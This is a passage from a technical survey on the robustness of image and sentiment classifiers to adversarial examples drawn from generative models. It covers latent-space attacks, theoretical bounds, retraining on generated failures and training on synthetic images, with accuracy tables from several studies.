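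To estimate $L$, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 latent vectors, tried 2,000 neighbours within distance 0.5 of each and recorded the steepest change. On MNIST, $L$ was 27 for an unconditional GAN and between 7.8 and 10.3 on the digits 0 to 4 for a conditional one, which only has to cover the variation within one class at a time. Random neighbours seldom lie in the steepest direction, so these values are underestimates, and the true limits on robustness are looser than the ones below.

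They then trained robust classifiers on generated images and attacked them with PGD on other images from the same generator. ImageNet10 is a set of small BigGAN images of ten ImageNet classes. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness. Perturbation sizes are $\ell_2$ distances.

| Generated dataset | Method | No attack | Change of 1 | Change of 2 | Change of 3 |
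|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| MNIST | Upper bound | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet10 | Upper bound | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

For changes of size 3, the best classifiers fall 38 percentage points below the bound on MNIST and 52 below on ImageNet10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples aren't theoretically inevitable for real images.

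The bounds are so high because, with $L$ around 10, a change of 3 in the image corresponds to a latent step of only about 0.3, which barely enlarges the region of errors. An attacker who searches the latent space isn't limited to small image changes. At the 1.5% error rate that Zhang and colleagues assume on MNIST, at least 80% of latent vectors lie within latent distance 3 of an error. A classifier could therefore come close to their bound for small image changes and still be easy to fool by latent search.

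Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors among generated images near each test image, by minimising over $z$ the image distance plus a weighted fooling loss. Classifiers resisted this attack much better than they resisted PGD, and came close to the bound, especially on ImageNet10. The search may explain part of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found it sensitive to its starting point and to the weight, and a search that misses errors makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

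### Two arguments for why latent search works

Song and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why small latent changes are enough. Suppose a binary classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent vector, $s\approx w\cdot z+b$. Moving each latent entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. This sum has one term per entry, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score.

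The sum should be compared with how much the score varies between ordinary draws. Under a standard Gaussian prior, $w\cdot z$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. The score can therefore move by at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$ standard deviations, a limit it reaches when all the weights have the same size. With 100 latent entries and $\epsilon=0.1$, the value in Song and colleagues' MNIST runs, the limit is one standard deviation. A classifier with a linear score and a 1% failure rate would then have failures within reach of 9% of starting points. This matches the figure in the table of distances because a linear score gives a flat boundary, for which the isoperimetric inequality is exact.

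Song and colleagues' attack can do better than 9% because it lets entries move further, with a penalty, and restarts when a search fails. A real classifier's failures may also be more scattered. Their argument assumes that the classifier is right for every starting point. This can't be exactly true of a linear score that depends on $z$, because such a score changes sign somewhere, so the score can be linear only near each starting point.

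The linear argument also assumes that the generator always produces the intended class. To explain why the classifier should err before an imperfect generator does, Song and colleagues use their bound for a random linear map with $m$ inputs, $n$ outputs and independent entries no larger than $K$. The bound has a term $\epsilon K m$ and a square-root term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

Independence adds nothing to this bound. Each output changes by

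$$\Big|\sum_{j=1}^m w_{ij}\,\Delta x_j\Big|\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^m |w_{ij}|\,|\Delta x_j|\;\le\;\epsilon K m,$$

so the average change is at most $\epsilon K m$ for every matrix with bounded entries, random or not. The square-root term only makes the bound weaker. It is also the only place where the number of outputs appears, so the proposition gives no reason to think that having many outputs makes a generator more stable.

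One more assumption would repair the argument. If the independent entries also have mean zero, McDiarmid's inequality, which Song and colleagues use in their proof, gives with probability $1-\delta$ an average change of at most

$$\epsilon K\left(\sqrt m+\sqrt{\frac{2m\,(m\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}\right).$$

At 95% probability, this is about $14\,\epsilon K$ for a generator with 100 inputs and 784 outputs, and about $321\,\epsilon K$ for a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. A single latent step cannot move hundreds of unrelated outputs in the same direction.

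In a trained generator, however, the outputs are related. For example, a latent change that thickens a stroke changes many neighbouring pixels together. If all outputs move together, having many of them doesn't limit the average change, which can again reach $\epsilon K m$. The comparison also assumes the same $K$ for both networks, and it only compares upper limits, so it doesn't show that the classifier's output actually changes more. The human labels are therefore much better evidence, and they differ widely between attacks and datasets.

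### Retraining against a generator

Retraining a classifier on generated examples works well against the generator that produced them. Ren and colleagues added 4,000 generated film reviews to the Rotten Tomatoes training set and 8,000 to the IMDB set, all of which had fooled their sentiment classifier. Accuracy on held-out generated reviews rose from 0 to more than 90%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed stable. Generating reviews from scratch was also more practical than altering real ones, because the roughly 8,000 real reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes training set limit how many altered reviews one can make. Getting more of the altered reviews to fool the classifier required a stronger attack, which made the text less fluent.

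The held-out reviews came from the same generator, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that generator, and the validity figures suggest that it did. When people read a sample of the generated reviews, they found the intended sentiment in about 75% of them. If the reviews used for retraining were similar, a classifier that labelled sentiment as people do would match about 75% of the intended labels. For at least 15 of every 100 reviews, a classifier that matches 90% must give the intended label when people would not. It could do so by recognising phrases that the generator uses when prompted for a positive review, whatever the review conveys.

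A developer can have people check the generated examples before retraining so that the classifier doesn't learn incorrect labels. To see whether the classifier has learned more than patterns specific to one generator, the developer would have to test it on adversarial examples from a generator that produced none of the training data.

Dunn and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker responds. They used an MNIST classifier with the architecture of Mądry's network and repeated the following round:

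1. Start from the same ordinary GAN and fine-tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps.
2. Generate 80,000 images that fool the classifier and add them to all earlier ones.
3. Train the classifier on the whole collection until it is almost always right.

In the first few rounds, each newly tuned generator eventually fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its images. A new generator could still do this after 30 rounds, when the collection contained about 2.4 million adversarial images. Dunn and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted generator is unlikely to run out of new ways to make the classifier fail.

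For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on images from Song and colleagues' latent search, with 64 new images at each of 300 steps. That attack soon stopped working. The search could find new latent vectors at each step, but the generator's weights stayed fixed, so the classifier only had to learn one generator's range of images.

The isoperimetric inequality only partly explains how robust a classifier can be to generated inputs. For a fixed generator, it guarantees that some failures lie near ordinary draws as long as the failure rate isn't zero. But changing the generator's weights produces images that the old generator couldn't produce from any latent vector, so a low failure rate on the old generator doesn't guarantee a low rate on the new one.

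The 80% after 30 rounds is probably higher than the real failure rate, because Dunn and colleagues report no human labels for these rounds. They also used the attack loss in 40% of the steps, often enough that it may have made the images less realistic. As the classifier improves, drawing the wrong class becomes an increasingly easy way for the generator to "fool" it. Training on such images with their intended labels would then teach the classifier mistakes. Human labels from the first and last rounds would show whether the attacker was still finding clear digits that the classifier misreads.

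### Training on latent perturbations

A developer can also search for errors during training, as in ordinary adversarial training, but change the latent vector instead of the pixels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, encode each training image $x_n$ as a latent vector $z_n$ and solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3} L\big(\theta,\,g(z_n+\zeta),\,y_n\big).$$

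The method trains a separate generator for each class, so a changed latent vector should still decode to the right class. Each generator's latent vector has ten entries, all kept between $-2$ and 2. The label $y_n$ comes from the real image, so the method doesn't sample from the prior.

This training lowered the error on ordinary test images, most clearly when there were few training images. The benefit depended on the generator. It was large for a synthetic set of letters that Stutz and colleagues knew exactly how to generate, still significant for EMNIST (a collection of handwritten characters), and small for FashionMNIST and CelebA, where their generators were poorer. On FashionMNIST, they recovered the benefit by searching over shifts, rotations and other simple transformations, which need no learned generator.

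Latent attacks succeeded less often on classifiers with lower test error, across training sets of different sizes. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to these attacks is essentially the same as good accuracy on new data. The isoperimetric inequality supports a weaker claim, that a low failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for failures to be far away, because two classifiers with the same rate can differ greatly in how widely their failures are scattered.

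When Stutz and colleagues trained on both latent and pixel changes, the latent changes improved accuracy but reduced robustness to pixel attacks. They found that ordinary adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training, because the classifier must also learn noise patterns that never occur in real images. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) describes a later method by Lin and colleagues that also trains on both kinds of change, to resist a broader range of attacks.

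### New generators and real photographs

The best evidence that gains can extend beyond one generator comes from detectors of AI-generated images. Zhou and colleagues searched for starting noise that a diffusion model would turn into images that fool a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a new detector with those images. Average accuracy in generalisation tests rose from 79.2% to 94.6%. Training on pixel attacks, including PGD, helped much less.

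This result may not extend to classifiers of objects or digits. A detector is supposed to learn the traces that generators leave, and different generators may leave similar traces. For a digit classifier, these traces are a distraction that can make it look robust only on generated images. Another difference is that the detector's training labels were certain to be correct.

For real photographs, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, offer the most direct test. They train a classifier entirely on images from a diffusion model. Whenever its accuracy on a real validation set stops improving, they generate new images with guidance towards high entropy,

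$$H=-\sum_y f(y\mid \hat x_0)\log f(y\mid \hat x_0),$$

and add them to the training set. Entropy is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so these are images it finds difficult, whether or not it gets them wrong.

The table compares this with training on real photographs and on unguided synthetic images. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the classes, and ImageNet-A contains real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

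| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6% | 44.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 64 million synthetic, unguided | 54.0% | 52.5% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| 9.1 million synthetic, guided | 55.1% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 13.4% |

Guidance improved accuracy on all four test sets with a seventh as many images, so training on difficult generated images can improve accuracy on real ones. But the classifier was far less accurate than one trained on real photographs, except on renditions and sketches. Most of its advantage on ImageNet-R was present without guidance. On ImageNet-A, which is closest to a test of natural failures, it was right less than half as often as the classifier trained on photographs. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues didn't test whether adding guided images to real ones helps, which is what most developers would want to know.

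Too much guidance reduced accuracy, probably because some of the most uncertain images were harmful outliers. Which images were difficult also changed during training. The classifier had often done better on a new image earlier in training than when it was added. A fixed collection of past failures therefore goes out of date, as it did in Dunn and colleagues' experiment, even without an attacker.

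A generative model can also help train a classifier without generating failures. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the classifier learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations during adversarial training, which consistently improved the results across datasets. Using a diffusion model as the classifier itself appears less promising. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with gradually increasing changes such as snow or a cartoon style, compared a diffusion classifier with two vision transformers on about 12,000 images. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 5 for one that first learned from images without labels. In the wider benchmark, pre-training on more labelled images improved robustness, but pre-training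 without labels helped more, and neither method needs a collection of failures.
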